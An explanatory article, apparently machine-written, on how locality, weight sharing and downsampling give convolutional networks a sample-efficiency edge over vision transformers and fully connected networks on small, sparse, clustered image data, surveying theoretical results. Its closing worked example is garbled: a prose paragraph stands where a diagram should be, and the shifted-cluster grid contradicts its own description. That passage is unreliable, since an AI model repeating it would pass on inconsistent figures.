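# Spatial inductive bias: when convolutional networks generalise better than vision transformers on small, sparse, spatially clustered data

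## How convolutional networks and vision transformers read an image

Convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) are the two main families of neural network for recognising what is in an image. A CNN applies the same small filters at every position of the image, while a ViT cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Does a CNN make fewer errors on new images when there are few training images and the informative parts of each image are small and close together? If so, which of its built-in assumptions explains the advantage, and on what data does the advantage disappear? *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) states the usual finding that ViTs can surpass CNNs after large-scale pretraining but fall clearly behind when trained from scratch (from random initial weights) on small datasets.

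The proposed explanation is inductive bias, the assumptions built into a model and its training that decide which of many fitting solutions it learns. For example, in the children's puzzle *Where's Waldo?*, the reader searches crowded drawings for a man in a striped jumper. If a child has found Waldo on three pages, each time in the left half, two rules fit: Waldo is the man in the striped jumper anywhere on the page, or only in the left half. The child chooses the first rule because they knew before seeing these pages that people look the same wherever they stand.

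Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, give the idea a logical form. The inductive bias of a learning algorithm $A$ is a minimal set of assumptions $B$ which, together with the training data $D$ and a new input $x$, is enough to deduce the algorithm's prediction:

$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash A(x, D)$$

According to Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, such assumptions often trade flexibility for better sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. A bias that does not match the data constrains the model too much and makes it worse. For example, a child who searches the whole page for Waldo would waste half of every search if the illustrator always put him on the left. Battaglia and colleagues also count data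 augmentation, weight decay and the optimiser as sources of bias, so two networks can differ in their assumptions for reasons that have little to do with their layers.

### One photograph in a convolutional network

Start with a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 numbers. A convolutional layer turns them into a stack of new grids, called channels or feature maps, by the following formula, adapted from Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a textbook chapter:

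$$Y_o(i,j) = t_o + \sum_{|p| \le m}\; \sum_{|q| \le m}\; \sum_{c} F_{o,c}(p,q)\; X_c(i+p,\; j+q)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $c$ indexes its channels, and $Y_o(i,j)$ is the value of output channel $o$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The offsets $p$ and $q$ count rows and columns from that position, each ranging from $-m$ to $m$, so with $m = 1$ the filter covers 3 by 3 pixels. Training sets the weights in the filter $F$ and the constant $t_o$. A simple nonlinear function follows, usually one that sets negative values to zero.

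The indices show the layer's two spatial assumptions. The offsets stop at $m$, so each output value depends only on a small neighbourhood, which is called locality. $F$ does not depend on $i$ or $j$, so the layer uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. A layer of 3 by 3 filters that turns the photograph into 64 feature maps has 1,792 adjustable numbers. A locally connected network (LCN), which keeps the small neighbourhoods but has separate weights at each position, would need about 90 million for the same layer. A fully connected network (FCN), in which every unit has its own weight for every value in the layer below, would need about 480 billion.

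Weight sharing makes a layer translation equivariant: when the input shifts, the output shifts by the same amount. If $T_v$ moves an image by the offset $v$, then $f(T_v X) = T_v f(X)$. The implication also runs the other way, and Dive into Deep Learning proves it with a single bright pixel. Feed a linear layer a black image with one bright pixel, and the output displays exactly the weights attached to that pixel. Move the pixel one step, and an equivariant layer must produce the same output moved one step, which forces the weights attached to the neighbouring pixel to be the same set, moved along. For a toy signal of eight numbers mapped to eight outputs, this reasoning cuts 64 free weights to 15, and locality with a reach of one cuts the 15 to three. (On a finite image, patterns near the border slide off the edge, and the property holds only away from it.)

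Equivariance preserves information about where a pattern is. To detect whether Waldo is anywhere on the page, a network needs invariance, meaning that its output stays the same when he moves, $f(T_v X) = f(X)$. It can achieve this at the end by taking the maximum or average of a feature map over all positions.

Most CNNs lose information about position earlier and in stages. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built a family of networks called VGG from 3 by 3 filters and five pooling steps. Each pooling step divides a feature map into squares of 2 by 2 values and keeps only the largest value in each square, discarding which of the four positions it came from. Pooling is a form of downsampling, which reduces spatial resolution between layers. A network can also downsample by moving its filter in steps larger than one.

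Stacking layers widens the region on which each unit depends. A unit in the first 3 by 3 layer covers 3 by 3 pixels. A unit in the second reads a 3 by 3 block of such units and so covers 5 by 5 pixels, and a unit in the third covers 7 by 7. That region is the unit's receptive field, the part of the input that can influence it. Three stacked layers with $C$ channels each have $27C^2$ weights, where a single layer of 7 by 7 filters would have $49C^2$. For any plain stack of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width

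$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ the step by which the filter of layer $i$ moves. The product explains why downsampling matters so much here: after every halving of resolution, each further layer adds twice as many input pixels to the receptive field. In the 16-layer version of VGG the photograph goes through these stages:

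| After pooling step | Grid | Channels | Input pixels between neighbouring units | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 128 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 256 | 8 | 44 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 16 | 100 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 32 | 212 |

Even at the last convolutional stage, no unit in VGG covers the full 224-pixel width of the photograph. VGG first combines information from the left and right edges in its three final fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each of the 49 remaining positions. Later designs mostly replaced these layers with an average over the grid. They also grew deeper. Araujo and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the photograph.

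A modern CNN can use distant context, but it weights its context heavily towards the centre. In three stacked 3 by 3 layers, the pixel at the centre of the receptive field can influence the top unit by 49 routes, and a pixel at the corner by only one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that in deep networks the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field has much influence.

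### The same photograph in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which applies the transformer, originally designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The network first divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers, and one learned linear projection, the same for all patches, maps them to a vector called a token. The network then adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, and uses its final value to predict the answer.

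At this point a token contains no information about where its patch was in the image. The network therefore adds a positional embedding to each token, using a different learned vector for each of the 14 by 14 positions. These vectors start out random, so at the beginning of training the embedding for the top left patch is no more similar to its neighbour's than to the bottom right patch's.

Then comes self-attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. From every token the layer computes three vectors by three learned projections: a query, a key and a value. Stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give the output

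$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ contains a score for each pair of tokens, computed from the query of one and the key of the other. The softmax function turns the scores in each row into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by $V$ then replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the values of all tokens, including its own. The divisor keeps the scores from growing too large when the vectors are long. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a range where it hardly responds to small changes, and learning would stall.

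Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The smallest standard ViT has 12 layers of 12 heads each, with $d = 64$. Each head computes a new 197 by 197 table of attention weights for every image, whereas a CNN's filter weights are fixed after training. After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. The *Transformers* chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* reduces the architecture to mixing tokens by a weighted sum and transforming each token separately. The ViT does not downsample, so its last layer has the same 14 by 14 grid as its first. Two patches in opposite corners can exchange information from the first layer on.

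Self-attention is permutation equivariant, as Mijangos and colleagues explain, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way without otherwise changing them. A ViT without positional embeddings would therefore give a photograph and a jumble of its patches the same label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this "bag of patches" approach on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. A simple classifier fitted to the network's output with five labelled images per class reached 61.4% accuracy without positional embeddings and 64.2% with them. Embeddings that encoded each patch's row and column did no better than embeddings that treated the patches as a single sequence. Removing positional embeddings lost only about three points, presumably because many objects can be recognised from the contents of a few patches. A task that depends on how the patches are arranged would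 lose more.

### What each design fixes and what it leaves to the data

Both networks learn their weights from examples. They differ in what those weights are free to express.

| | CNN | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Which positions interact in one layer | Fixed: those under the filter | Learned: any pair, depending on content |
| Weights at different positions | The same | The same, but positional embeddings allow different behaviour in different places |
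| Two-dimensional layout | Fixed by the grid in every layer | Fixed only by the cutting into patches; the rest learned |
| Resolution | Falls in steps | Constant |

A ViT makes some assumptions about space, although, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues write, "all spatial relations between the patches have to be learned from scratch". Raschka, in *Large Training Sets for Vision Transformers*, likens ViTs to fully connected networks because neither has a built-in equivariance to shifts. This is right for the complete network. Moving an object by 16 pixels gives its tokens different positional embeddings, and moving it by five changes the contents of the patches themselves.

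Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* that a ViT's individual layers do apply the same weights at every location, both in the patch projection and in every later block. They add that cutting the image into patches is itself a form of locality, because the 256 pixels of a patch are always combined into one token, while information from outside the patch can enter only through attention. The patch projection is in effect a convolution with a 16 by 16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. It has about 590,000 weights, whereas a fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes would have 22.7 billion. Vaswani and colleagues likewise describe the small network that follows attention as two convolutions with filters of width one.

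Self-attention in a ViT lets every token draw on every other, which is called global attention. Mijangos and colleagues prove that self-attention assumes a "fully connected graph" in this sense, but a ViT is not a fully connected network. Setting the scores of chosen token pairs to minus infinity before the softmax removes the connections between them. If only tokens within a fixed neighbourhood stay connected, the result is windowed attention, which restores some of the CNN's locality.

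A model does not necessarily benefit from an assumption built into it. Nguyen and colleagues removed the patches and made every pixel a token. On CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy rose from 83.7% with patches of 2 by 2 pixels to 86.4% with single pixels. The pixel version had four times as many tokens, which may explain part of the gain, but it was still accurate without the locality that patches impose.

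### Small, sparse and clustered data

Discussions of "small, sparse data" tend to run together five conditions that call for different remedies.

A dataset may have few examples, as when a hospital has only 200 labelled scans. An input has a sparse signal when only a few of its positions carry information about the label. A lesion ten pixels across in a 224 by 224 scan covers about 80 of 50,176 pixels, and the signal would still be sparse if the hospital had a million such scans. Labels are sparse when only a few inputs are labelled, though the inputs themselves may be plentiful. For example, an exploration company may have magnetic and gravity readings for every square kilometre of a region but know of only twelve gold deposits there.

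Clustering also occurs at two levels. In a clustered signal, the informative positions lie close together within one input, like a group of tiny calcium specks in one corner of a mammogram. The same number of specks scattered over the whole image would be just as sparse but not clustered. Clustered samples are training examples drawn from neighbouring places and therefore alike. If all twelve gold deposits lie along one fault, they share much of their geology, so a model learns less from them than it would from twelve deposits in separate districts. A CNN's locality is an assumption about pixels inside one input, so it may help the network find the specks, but it cannot make the deposits independent examples.

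## How locality and weight sharing reduce the number of examples needed

To work out how many training examples locality and weight sharing save, theorists usually design a task simple enough to analyse, then prove how many examples different networks need to learn it. A fully connected network (FCN) has neither property, a locally connected network (LCN) has only locality, and a CNN has both. Comparing the FCN with the LCN therefore shows how many examples locality saves, and comparing the LCN with the CNN shows how many more weight sharing saves.

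### A pattern hidden in one patch

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, analysed a task much like finding Waldo. Each image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels. One patch, which varies at random from image to image, contains a pattern $w^*$, a vector of length 1. The label $y$ is $+1$ if the pattern appears as it is and $-1$ if it appears with its sign flipped, like a photographic negative. Noise covers the whole image, so if the pattern sits in patch $i$, patch $j$ contains

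$$x^{(j)} = \begin{cases} y\,w^* + \sigma\,\varepsilon^{(j)} & \text{if } j = i \\ \sigma\,\varepsilon^{(j)} & \text{if } j \neq i \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon^{(j)}$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The signal is sparse, because only $d$ of the $kd$ pixels carry information about the label, and it is clustered, because those pixels all lie in one patch.

Each of the three networks has a single layer of $k$ units and adds up their outputs. In the CNN, unit $i$ receives patch $i$, and all units share one vector of $d$ weights. In the LCN, unit $i$ also receives only patch $i$ but has its own $d$ weights. In the FCN, every unit receives all $kd$ pixels. All three use an activation function that sets small responses to zero, so a good threshold removes responses to patches that contain only noise.

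A greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels, for example, divides into 49 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so $k = 49$ and $d = 256$. The figures in the last column ignore constants, logarithms and noise.

| Network | Weights | Examples needed, in order of magnitude | With k = 49, d = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | $d$ = 256 | at most $k + d$ | 305 |
| LCN | $kd$ = 12,544 | at least $kd$ | 12,544 |
| FCN | $k^2d$ = 614,656 | at least $k^2d$ | 614,656 |

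The CNN's bound is an upper bound because Lahoti and colleagues give a training procedure for which that many examples are enough. The bounds for the LCN and the FCN are lower bounds that hold for gradient descent and similar algorithms. Lahoti and colleagues also prove that about $k(k+d)$ examples, here 14,945, are enough for the LCN, so the number it needs is known to within a narrow range.

The ratios are more informative than the counts because every bound also contains the factor $\sigma^2$, and the formal theorem for FCNs assumes that $\sigma^2$ is at most about $1/k$. With $\sigma^2 = 1/49$, the three counts fall to about 6, 256 and 12,544, but the LCN still needs about 41 times as many examples as the CNN, and the FCN needs 49 times as many as the LCN.

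The factor $d$ arises because any network must estimate the pattern's $d$ unknown values. The LCN has to do this separately for every patch, because a page with Waldo in the top left corner changes only the weights for that corner and doesn't help the network recognise him in the bottom right. The proof therefore splits the task into $k$ subtasks, one for each position, and each subtask receives only $1/k$ of the examples. If a subtask needs about $d$ examples, the whole task needs about $kd$.

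The FCN has the same $k$ subtasks, but each takes more examples to learn because its units take the whole image as input and its architecture doesn't specify which 256 pixels belong together. To recognise the pattern in one position, it has to find the right direction in a space of $kd$ dimensions, which takes about $kd$ examples, compared with $d$ for the LCN. All $k$ positions together therefore take about $k^2d$ examples.

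The CNN's architecture fixes the patch boundaries in advance, so it doesn't have to learn them from examples. It also uses the same weights at every position, so an example with the pattern in any position improves detection at all of them. Lahoti and colleagues would have expected a bound of $d$. They attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis of gradient descent, but add that efficient training may really need the extra examples. Their training procedure has two steps. The first aligns the filter only weakly with the pattern, but well enough for the threshold to remove most of the noise patches. The second uses the less noisy responses to align the filter closely.

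The task is easier for the CNN because the pattern always fits exactly inside one patch, so the network doesn't have to cope with shifts of a few pixels. The reduction in examples also depends on clustering. If the 256 informative pixels were scattered evenly over the image, each patch would hold only about five, too few to stand out from the noise, and a filter confined to one patch would be poorly suited to the task.

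### Why the number of weights does not explain the gap

In the table, the bounds for the LCN and the FCN equal their numbers of weights. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that having more weights doesn't fully explain why a network needs more examples. A wide enough FCN can compute the same function as any CNN if its surplus weights are zero and the remaining ones are equal across positions. If a training algorithm always found that solution, the FCN would need no more examples than the CNN. A proof that the FCN needs more must therefore concern the training algorithm as well as the network.

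Experiments also suggest that the number of weights does not explain the advantage of CNNs. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained CNNs and fully-connected networks with two, four and six layers and many different widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The CNNs were more accurate regardless of the number of weights.

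Li and colleagues base their proof on a symmetry of gradient descent. Suppose you multiply every image, written as a vector of pixel values, by the same orthogonal matrix $U$. This is a rotation in the space of all possible images. It preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, but it mixes every pixel with every other, so to a human viewer the result looks like static. The FCN's first layer computes $Ax$ from an image $x$. If the weights start at $AU^T$ instead of $A$, the first layer computes

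$$AU^T\,Ux = Ax$$

from the scrambled image, exactly what it computed from the original. The gradient update preserves this relation at every step, so the two networks make identical predictions to the end of training. Since random Gaussian starting weights are as likely to be $AU^T$ as $A$, an FCN learns the scrambled images just as well as the originals. It therefore gains nothing from the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, because scrambling destroys that fact and leaves the network's accuracy unchanged.

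A simple case shows why this requires more training examples. Suppose each image has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, whose value is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is that sign. Because of the symmetry, the FCN's prediction for a new image can depend only on the inner products between that image and the training images. If the new image's nonzero pixel was zero in every training image, all these products are zero for either sign, so the network cannot distinguish $+1$ from $-1$. After $d/2$ examples, this is still true of at least half the pixels, so the network gets at least a quarter of its test images wrong. A shared filter one pixel wide can learn the rule from a single example.

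Li and colleagues prove their main theorem for Gaussian noise images, classified by which half of the image has the larger sum of squared pixel values. A CNN needs a constant number of examples, whatever the image size, while an FCN needs on the order of $d^2$. In their experiment, they labelled 32 by 32 colour images by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. CNNs outperformed FCNs on both noise images and real photographs from CIFAR-10.

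The rotation argument doesn't cover Adam and AdaGrad, two popular algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight separately, because they lack the rotation symmetry. Reordering the pixels the same way in every image still doesn't affect how well an FCN trained with them performs, but these reorderings are a much smaller set of transformations than rotations. For these algorithms, Li and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound of order $d$, on a task that resembles texture recognition.

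LCNs and CNNs have even fewer symmetries. In the task of Lahoti and colleagues, rotating the inputs within each patch leaves an LCN's performance unchanged even if the rotation differs between patches, but leaves a CNN's unchanged only if the rotation is the same in every patch. Reordering the patches affects neither network's performance. The more transformations leave a network's performance unchanged, the more tasks it has to distinguish using only the examples.

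Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, used this idea before Lahoti and colleagues to show that the three architectures need different numbers of examples. On an input of $4d$ numbers, their CNN needs about $\log^2 d$ examples, an LCN about $d$ and an FCN at least $d^2$. For $d = 1{,}024$, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, the CNN needs about 100 examples, the LCN about 1,024 and the FCN at least about a million. Their lower bound for LCNs also holds for training with Adam.

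Lahoti and colleagues criticise both earlier tasks because the label depends on all the pixels, whereas a photograph of a cat keeps its label when the cat moves and the background changes. They also note that Wang and Wu derive the CNN's figure for the network that best fits the data, without showing that gradient descent would find that network. The planted pattern is a better model of small, sparse and clustered data on both points.

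### When the pattern stays in one place

Weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed only if the pattern can appear in different positions. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied strings of $n$ bits in which the label depends on $k$ consecutive bits in a fixed position. They prove that when $k$ is about $\log n$, gradient descent can train a CNN on this task in time polynomial in $n$. A locally connected network (LCN), which doesn't share weights, does just as well because it doesn't have to learn the pattern again at other positions.

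An FCN makes almost no progress at the start of training in their hard case, where the label is the product of the $k$ relevant bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. Because the FCN's starting weights treat all bits alike, a run of neighbours is as hard to find as any other set of $k$ bits. With 1,024 bits and $k = 10$, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets, of which only 1,015 are consecutive. The signal in the first gradient shrinks as the number of possible sets grows, and becomes too weak to guide training unless the network is enormous. This result concerns computing time rather than the number of examples. Lahoti and colleagues note that it relies on the gradient being too small for a machine of finite precision and gives no lower bound on the number of examples an FCN needs.

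Wang and Wu show that a deep CNN can learn a sparse signal, here a function of a few pixels, from about $\log^2 d$ examples even when those pixels lie at opposite ends of the input. In their construction, each layer moves a filter of width two in steps of two and keeps one value from every neighbouring pair. Ten such layers reduce 1,024 values to one, and the choice of left or right in each layer gives one binary digit of the selected value's position. This takes only 20 weights, two in each layer. To select several pixels, the network uses one channel for each. The result again concerns the best-fitting network, so it shows that a CNN can in principle learn distant sparse signals from this few examples, but not that ordinary training will do so.

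### Exact learning curves for CNNs and LCNs

Bounds of this kind show how requirements grow but not how the error falls during training. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculate the error throughout training in a teacher-student model, where a student network learns to reproduce the labels produced by a teacher network with fixed weights.

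An input has $P$ positions, each described by $D$ numbers. This resembles a deep layer of a CNN, which has few positions and many channels. The teacher is a CNN with a filter that covers $K$ neighbouring positions:

$$y = \sum_{p=0}^{P-1} g\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{KD}} \sum_{l=0}^{K-1} w_l \cdot x_{p+l}\right) + \sigma\,\xi$$

Here $w_l$ is the part of the filter applied to the $l$th position it covers, $g$ is an S-shaped function, and $\xi$ is random noise in the label. The positions form a ring, so the filter wraps around from the last to the first. The student is either a CNN with its own shared filter or an LCN with a separate filter at each of the $P$ positions. Both use neighbourhoods at least as wide as the teacher's. Each training step uses one new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

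When $D$ is large, the random details average out, leaving a few quantities such as the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's. Mori and Weber derive differential equations that predict how these quantities change. Simulations with $D = 1{,}000$ already follow the predicted curves.

If the positions are statistically independent, weight sharing speeds up learning by exactly $P$. Write $\alpha$ for the number of examples divided by $D$. The errors then satisfy

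$$\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}(P\alpha) = \varepsilon_{\text{CNN}}(\alpha)$$

With 49 positions, the LCN needs 49,000 examples to reach an error that the CNN reaches after 1,000. Each example contributes to the CNN's filter once for every position, but to each of the LCN's filters only once, at that filter's own position. The factor of 49 agrees with the order-$k$ increase in examples that Lahoti and colleagues found, but here it holds along the entire training curve and for any learning rate.

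Training on shifted copies of each example, a form of data augmentation, can reduce the number of examples a network needs about as much as weight sharing does. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) analyses a related model in which $r$ patterns are cyclic shifts of one another, and proves that an ordinary network needs $r$ times as many examples as one with shared weights. However, the difference vanishes, up to logarithmic factors, if training also includes every shifted copy of each example. A CNN's advantage from weight sharing should therefore shrink when the model it is compared with trains on thoroughly shifted images.

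The benefit of locality is smaller in Mori and Weber's model. By solving the equations numerically, they find that a CNN student whose filter is exactly as wide as the teacher's needs a number of examples proportional to $D$. A wider filter raises this to $D \log D$, because it can reproduce the teacher's filter in more than one position. Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. The student can place a copy of the teacher's filter on the left, in the middle or on the right, and all three placements give perfect predictions. Training first reaches a state where the left and right placements match the teacher equally well, and the error stops falling. Training can leave this state only through the small chance asymmetry of the starting weights, which is of order $1/\sqrt{D}$. The asymmetry grows exponentially, so the time it takes to become large is proportional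 to $\log D$.

Mori and Weber hold the number of positions fixed while $D$ grows, so their constants absorb any dependence on filter width, such as the FCN's extra factor of $k$ in the planted-pattern task. Their result therefore doesn't show that locality reduces the number of examples by only a logarithmic factor in general.

### When the positions resemble one another

Neighbouring parts of a real image are rarely independent. For example, a patch of sky is likely to be next to more sky. Mori and Weber therefore repeat the analysis with a correlation $c$ between positions, and find that the ranking can reverse. In one of their examples, the LCN learned faster than the CNN at equal learning rates, even without any adjustment for the LCN's $P$ separate filters.

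The reversal is clearest after long training. Noise in the labels keeps pushing the weights around, so with a constant learning rate $\eta$ the error never reaches zero but settles at a noise floor. For small learning rates, the LCN's floor is proportional to $\eta\sigma^2P$ and does not depend on $c$. Dividing Mori and Weber's formula for the CNN by the one for the LCN gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{CNN}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}} = 1 + c\,(P-1)\,\sqrt{\frac{1+2T}{(1+T)^2 - c^2T^2}}$$

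where $T$ measures the size of the teacher's weights. With $P = 6$, $T = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the ratio is $1 + 2.24$, so the CNN's floor is about 3.2 times as high.

Using the same filter everywhere hurts the CNN here. If that filter is slightly wrong and the positions contain similar inputs, it makes similar errors at all of them, and the errors add up in the output. The LCN's filters are wrong in unrelated ways, so their errors partly cancel. The CNN's floor therefore grows with the square of the number of positions, while the LCN's grows only in proportion to it.

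A practitioner would tune the learning rate for each network, so comparing them at equal rates is unfair. Mori and Weber also compare the two networks at their best constant rates for a given training horizon, the number of examples at which training stops. In this comparison, the LCN has the lower error when the horizon is short and the correlations are strong, and the CNN has the lower error at long horizons. The CNN's best rate is lower than the LCN's whenever the positions are correlated. Because the noise floor is proportional to the rate, the lower rate makes up for the CNN's disadvantage.

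Part of the LCN's lead over the CNN at short horizons comes from its lower initial error. With random weights and correlated positions, the CNN's outputs add up in the same direction, which makes its initial error larger. For $P = 4$, $T = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the formulas give an error of 6.5 for an untrained CNN and 4.6 for an untrained LCN. The LCN's lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it learns more about the pattern from a small dataset.

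Two features of the model limit how well its results apply to photographs and maps. First, the correlation is the same between every pair of positions, whereas in natural images it falls with distance. The equations allow for this, but Mori and Weber leave it to later work. Second, training uses each example only once, so the model excludes memorisation. A network with only 200 labelled scans would train on each scan many times and could memorise them.

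### Which assumption matters more?

In the planted-pattern task, locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about $k$. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, find a less equal split between the two. They study kernel regression, which predicts the value for a new input from the training examples, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity. Very wide neural networks behave like this when their weights barely change during training.

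The test error of such a method typically falls as a power of the number of examples $n$, so that $\varepsilon \sim n^{-\beta}$. Without special assumptions about the target, $\beta$ is about $1/d$ for an input of $d$ numbers. This is the curse of dimensionality: for large inputs the error hardly falls at all. Favero and colleagues let the target be a sum of functions that each depend on a short stretch of $t$ neighbouring numbers, and give the learner a filter of width $s$. As long as $s$ is at least $t$, they find

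$$\beta = \frac{\alpha_t}{s}$$

where $\alpha_t$ measures how smooth the target is. The size of the whole input has dropped out. With $\alpha_t = 1$, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples for a filter of width 3, and 512 times as many for one of width 9. If the filter is narrower than the stretch on which the target depends, the error stops falling however many examples arrive.

The exponent is the same with and without weight sharing. If the target applies the same function to every patch, a learner without weight sharing needs $P$ times as many examples, where $P$ is the number of patches. This matches Mori and Weber's factor. Favero and colleagues conclude that locality, not translation invariance, overcomes the curse of dimensionality. They derive the exponent with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but it agrees with their simulations, even at 100 to 1,000 examples.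 The error also fell faster with smaller filters on CIFAR-10.

For small datasets, though, the constant factor matters more than this conclusion suggests. Suppose there are 49 patches, $\alpha_t = 1$, and all learning curves start from the same error at $n = 1$. With filters of width 3, removing weight sharing multiplies the error by about 3.7 at any number of examples. Widening the filter from 3 to 9 multiplies the error by about 3.2 at 200 examples and by 9 at 20,000. For a hospital with 200 scans, weight sharing would therefore reduce error slightly more than narrowing the filter from 9 to 3 would, but with 20,000 scans it would reduce error much less than the narrower filter.

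An oversized filter does much more harm in Favero and colleagues' analysis, where it worsens the exponent, than in Mori and Weber's, where it only adds a logarithm. Favero and colleagues use kernel regression, which has a fixed measure of similarity and so can't learn to ignore the useless part of the filter, whereas Mori and Weber's student network adjusts its filter until that part shrinks to zero. Networks in practice learn their filters, so the kernel result probably overstates the harm from a filter that is somewhat too wide.

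### Small receptive fields make memorising harder

*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains the value of locality without assuming anything about how the labels depend on the input. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ overshoots wherever the training loss curves too sharply, so it can settle only at solutions whose largest curvature is at most about $2/\eta$. The paper examines whether this restriction rules out networks that have merely memorised their training examples.

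For a two-layer FCN on high-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a sphere, it does not. A unit can respond to a single training example and to nothing else, and such a specialised unit adds little curvature. But if each unit reads only $m$ of the $d$ input values, it has to deal with small patches, and most patches of such an input lie close together near zero. It is then hard for a unit to respond to one patch without responding to many others, and a unit that responds to many patches does add curvature. Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test error shrinks at a rate of

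$$n^{-1/6 + O(m/d)}$$

when the patches are small compared with the input. For FCNs no useful guarantee of this kind exists.

The guaranteed rate is slow. With an exponent of one sixth, halving the gap takes 64 times as many examples. The gap shrank faster in simulations, with exponents of 0.34, 0.69 and 0.86 for inputs of 100, 200 and 400 values, compared with 0.03 for an FCN on 10 values. The proof doesn't need weight sharing, so the guarantee comes from locality alone.

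Small patches alone do not guarantee generalisation. Liang and colleagues also prove that a network can memorise every label and still satisfy the curvature condition if each example with a nonzero label contains an extreme patch that appears nowhere else in the training data. For example, if every scan had a different patient number printed brightly in one corner, a filter could respond to that number and ignore the tissue.

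Small filters seem to protect against fitting noise in ordinary photographs. In CIFAR-10, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains 27 numbers, but three directions account for 90% of the variation among patches, while whole images need more than 100 directions to reach the same share. When Liang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, the FCN fitted the noise and the network with 3 by 3 filters largely did not. Small filters might not offer the same protection on a dataset with rarer and stranger patches.

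### What these results leave open about transformers

These results all compare CNNs with LCNs or FCNs, not with transformers. A ViT also shares weights across patches, so it may not have to relearn a pattern in each of the 49 positions, and Liang and colleagues list ViTs among the architectures built from small local units. But none of these bounds includes the examples needed to learn which patches should exchange information. The planted-pattern task's figures of 12,544 and 614,656 examples are therefore not estimates of what a ViT would need. Such an estimate would have to come from theory that includes attention.

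## How downsampling helps when informative features are sparse and can move

Unlike the pattern in the planted-pattern task, a lesion in a real scan can straddle two patches, and its parts can lie closer together in one patient than in another. CNNs solve this problem mainly by downsampling, which discards exact positions step by step. Locality and weight sharing don't solve it, because the output of an equivariant layer moves whenever the lesion moves.

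### A small cluster on an empty background

Suppose an 8 by 8 pixel image is all zeros except for a cluster of four ones. A 2 by 2 filter whose weights all equal 1 moves over the image in steps of two, counting the active pixels in each 2 by 2 block. Applying the filter twice reduces the image to a 4 by 4 grid and then to a 2 by 2 grid. Dots stand for zeros.

```
Original cluster

Downsampling can gather a sparse feature into fewer cells and make the output depend less on the feature's exact position. For example, consider an 8×8 input that is zero except for a 2×2 patch of ones in its top-left quadrant. Summing each non-overlapping 2×2 block gives a 4×4 grid, and repeating the step gives a 2×2 grid with 4 in the top-left cell and zeros elsewhere. The final grid is the same wherever the patch lies within that quadrant, and the next layer has 4 cells to process instead of 64.

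The same cluster, one pixel further left

. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. 1 1 . . . . .      . . . .
. 1 1 . . . . .      2 2 . .      4 .
. . . . . . . .  ->  . . . .  ->  . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
```

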